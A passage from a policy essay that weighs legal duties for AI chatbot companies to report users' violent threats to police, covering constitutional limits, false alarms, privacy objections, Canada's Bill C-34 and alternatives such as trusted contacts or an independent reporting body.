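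Congress dealt with this problem in the law on child sexual abuse material, which requires companies to report what they find but not to search for it. Appeals courts have generally accepted that a company scanning its own service under that law is not a government agent. A law on threats could work the same way, requiring OpenAI to report dangerous conversations that its staff had read but letting it decide how closely to monitor users. Zadig's objection is therefore strong against a duty to monitor users but much weaker against a duty to report what a company already knows.

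Jenin Younes, an American civil liberties lawyer, makes a similar distinction. Forcing companies to build a surveillance system is "probably a bridge too far for me", Younes said in Grenada Chronicle's *The chatbot murder guide* (2026), a copy of an Al Jazeera article. Younes finds the question especially difficult for companies that, unlike OpenAI, don't already screen chats for threats.

Human review would still matter under such a law. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the federal appeals court that covers California ruled that police had needed a warrant to open email attachments reported by Google. Google's software had matched the files to known abuse images, but no Google employee had looked at them. If a classifier flagged a conversation and no employee read it, police who read it without a warrant could face the same objection.

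Case law also weakens the comparison with banks. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Miller* (1976) that customers have no Fourth Amendment protection for records their bank keeps about them. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it declined to extend that reasoning to phone-location records because they reveal so much about a person's life. Months of conversation with a chatbot can reveal more than location records, so the reasoning in *Miller* may not extend to them either.

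The loss of evidence would matter more for punishing an attack than for preventing one. Officers don't need admissible evidence to persuade a family to lock up its guns, but they might need it to get a warrant to search the house.

Canada would face a similar problem because section 8 of the Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects people against unreasonable searches by the state. According to Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a law authorizing a search must intrude on privacy no more than reasonably necessary. A duty to report only serious threats that staff had already read would be more likely to pass that test than a duty to scan everything.

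### When the report is wrong

In August 2026, Anthropic reported a Claude user for threatening its chief executive. The user later told The San Francisco Standard that he had been joking. Police neither charged nor detained him, according to Grenada Chronicle, so if the report was a mistake, the outcome was about as good as it could have been. He had said he had a rifle and named a target, and he should have expected someone to check.

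Other mistakes have done more harm. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's infection for a doctor, and Google reported him for child abuse. The police cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account, the Times found in 2022. People can also die during police visits meant to help them. In June 2020 a police officer in Edmundston, New Brunswick, shot and killed Chantel Moore, a 26-year-old Indigenous woman, while checking on her safety.

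OpenAI gave this kind of harm as a reason for not reporting Van Rootselaar. It said "over-enforcement" could hurt young people if, for example, officers turned up unannounced at their door (Owen and Hayes, 2026, *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*). The risk is real, but it depends a lot on how the police respond to a report, since they can phone a parent first or bring a mental-health worker.

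Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at the University of Oxford, says current models can't reliably tell a hypothetical conversation from one likely to lead to harm. He gives the examples of a writer working out a murder plot and a graduate student studying dangerous pathogens. He also says identifying a credible threat may mean looking across a user's interactions. If so, a company would make fewer mistakes by reading more of what people write, which privacy advocates want to prevent.

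A reporting law could also make people in distress stop talking. The best evidence comes from therapy. In a 2014 study, the economist Griffin Edwards compared US states before and after they adopted duties to warn like the one in *Tarasoff*, and estimated that mandatory duties raised homicides by 5%. Patients may have avoided treatment or hidden their violent thoughts, and therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. This is only one study, and murder rates change for many reasons, so the 5% estimate deserves little weight, though the possibility that a duty to warn could lead to more deaths deserves more.

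The comparison with therapy is limited because a therapist can treat a violent patient, whereas the chatbots that Moore and colleagues studied seldom discouraged violence. If an angry user stops confiding in a chatbot like that, it isn't clear that anyone is worse off. The loss would be greater for a lonely or suicidal person who is no danger to others and has nobody else to talk to. OpenAI already tells users that it may contact the police, but nobody has shown how many people hold back as a result, or how many more would if the law required companies to report threats.

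### Geist and Whittaker on privacy

Geist distinguishes between regulating what a chatbot writes and monitoring what its users write. Governments already regulate what chatbots write when they try to stop them from encouraging suicide. He thinks monitoring users would be hard to limit to chatbots, because most writing now passes through a technology company. A standard for ChatGPT would presumably also apply to texts, emails and documents stored online.

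In *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI Chatbots*, Geist (2026) argued that a conversation with a chatbot resembles a private message more than a social media post because it has no audience. Canada's failed online harms bill, C-63, deliberately exempted private messages and mostly did not require companies to search for harmful content. Geist argued that reporting threats from chats would almost inevitably mean analyzing private exchanges.

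The comparison with email is fair as far as privacy goes, but ChatGPT takes part in the conversations and OpenAI's staff already read some of them. This gives the company more responsibility than a mail carrier has.

Geist would start by making companies publish their standards for going to the police, along with yearly totals of what they disclose. If those standards proved too strict, he would have the government develop uniform ones. He also thinks OpenAI should be judged on whether it had a sound process and followed it. That is fair to the employees who had to decide, but following a process doesn't show that the process was good.

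Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, goes further. She has long argued that a system for scanning private messages can't be kept to the good purposes people build it for, and in 2023 she said Signal would leave the United Kingdom rather than weaken its encryption, which prevents even the company from reading users' messages. The host of her interview with the Centre for Media, Technology & Democracy, *In the Wake of Tumbler Ridge, Can We Trade Privacy for Safety?* (2026), noted in the introduction that there is almost certainly illegal activity on Signal that nobody at the company knows about.

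Her objection is weaker in the case of OpenAI, which already keeps and examines its users' chats. A narrow reporting duty wouldn't create that surveillance, although it would give the state some of the information collected. The objection is much stronger against a law written as if every company could read its users' conversations. The White Hatter points out that the company behind an encrypted chatbot such as Lumo can't. Lawmakers would have to either exempt these services, in which case some dangerous users would move to them, or effectively ban them.

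### A regulator for chatbots

Taylor Owen and Helen Hayes, who work at that McGill University center, agree that companies shouldn't simply have to monitor private chats and report them, but they don't want to let the companies set the threshold themselves. On 24 February 2026, the day OpenAI's executives came to Ottawa, Owen and Hayes sent two federal ministers a memo urging them to bring chatbots under a revised online harms law.

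They argued that reporting is a last resort, used only when harm is already close. The law they proposed would make companies assess the risks of their products, publish plans to reduce them and design safer chatbots for minors. An independent regulator would enforce the law and would know how each company flags conversations, when it goes to the police and how it handles users in other countries. They called OpenAI's worry about frightening young people "not entirely unreasonable" but said a company shouldn't settle that question alone.

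The government responded with Bill C-34, introduced in June and still not law in late September, according to paNOW. The bill doesn't require anyone to call the police. According to Geist's *Everything All At Once* (2026), chatbot companies would have to publish their criteria for doing so, "if any", and how many times they did. A later review would consider whether to make reporting compulsory. A similar clause for other online services, quoted in Freezenet's *An Analysis of Bill C-34*, would also make operators name each police agency they notified and describe the circumstances.

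The bill would also require chatbots to interrupt users who express an intention to kill or seriously hurt someone, and direct them to a crisis service. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) notes that the service must offer a person who is immediately available. The law firm expects the bill to take years to come fully into force because many details depend on regulations that do not yet exist.

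Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian legal advocacy group, thinks even this goes too far. In an Epoch Times article on the bill, he argues that penalties of up to 3% of global revenue will lead companies to watch users more closely and send false positives to the police to be safe. He is probably right that companies will watch users more closely, because a chatbot can't interrupt a threat without detecting it. His argument about the police is weaker, because the bill would penalize a company for hiding its reporting criteria, but a company that made no reports and said so would comply with that part of the bill.

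### Telling someone other than the police

A parent or friend may be able to help a user without frightening them or giving them a police record. OpenAI already notifies some parents, and in April 2026 it said it would soon let adults choose a trusted contact for the company to notify if the user seemed to need support. Notifying a parent or friend requires much weaker evidence than calling the police, since a mistake does less damage.

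Alerting a contact also depends on the right person receiving the message. A user planning an attack can decline to name anyone, or name someone who will ignore the message. If Van Rootselaar had been able to choose a contact, she might have chosen the friend who, prosecutors allege, knew her plans and helped. A parent who learns that their child is writing about murder may be one of the people in danger.

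Another possibility is an independent body that receives reports from every company and decides which ones the police should see. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children does something similar for child sexual abuse material. A body for threats could employ psychologists and specialists in assessing violence, and it could connect reports from different services. Van Rootselaar used ChatGPT and allegedly discussed the attack on Discord, so neither company had all the information.

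Such a body could fail as OpenAI did. Prevent, a British government program that tries to stop people from becoming terrorists, received three referrals about Axel Rudakubana between 2019 and 2021. Officials closed the case each time, partly because he had no clear ideology. In July 2024 he murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport. An independent body might also still be subject to the Fourth Amendment. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), an appeals court treated the National Center, which is formally a private nonprofit, as part of the government.

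### The proposals applied to the two cases

| Proposal | A report about Livelsberger? | A report about Van Rootselaar? |
|---|---|---|
| Bank-style reports of suspicious activity | Possibly, but perhaps too late | Almost certainly |
| A duty to report credible threats found in human review | No | Probably, depending on whose judgment counts |
| Published criteria and yearly totals | No | No, unless publication led OpenAI to lower its threshold |
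| A regulator for chatbots | Probably not | Only if it had made OpenAI change its threshold |
| A message to a parent or trusted contact | No | Possibly to her mother, but not to the police |
| An independent body | Unlikely | Probably, if companies had to report to it |

Marple's bank-style rule is the only proposal with a real chance of catching Matthew Livelsberger, because it covers activity that looks suspicious even if nobody has made a threat. Asking about explosives, guns and an anonymous phone in one session might well qualify. But if OpenAI had the 30 days that banks get, it could have filed its report as late as 26 January 2025, more than three weeks after he died. Any rule broad enough to cover him would also cover a lot of target shooters, and to stop him, the police would have had to pick out his report from the ones about them within five days. A small chance of stopping him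 does not justify a rule that broad.

Van Rootselaar's case is a much better argument for a duty to report, since OpenAI had already done the hard work of finding her. Lior's narrow duty avoids most of Zadig's objection and much of German's. It could start with the most serious threats that staff have reviewed.

The duty leaves open whose judgment counts. Some of OpenAI's reviewers reportedly took Van Rootselaar more seriously than the company did. If the duty depended on the company's official conclusion, OpenAI could have obeyed the law without reporting anything. The bank rule depends on whether there was reason to suspect something, so a regulator can later question the bank's judgment. The European Union has a comparable rule for companies that host users' content. They must promptly tell the authorities about information that makes them suspect a crime threatening someone's life, even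 if the crime is only likely to happen. It is unsettled whether a chatbot counts as a host.

A narrow duty with that kind of standard looks like the best of these options, if reports go to people who are trained to assess violence and can check the reports against police records. It would still produce some false alarms. The law should punish companies only for clear failures, because otherwise they will report everything.

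Published totals would not be enough to check how companies apply a reporting requirement. Bill C-34 would count the users a company reported, so the count would have left out Van Rootselaar's account, which OpenAI decided not to refer to the police. A regulator that could also inspect a sample of the cases closed without a report would have had some chance of finding her account before February 2026.
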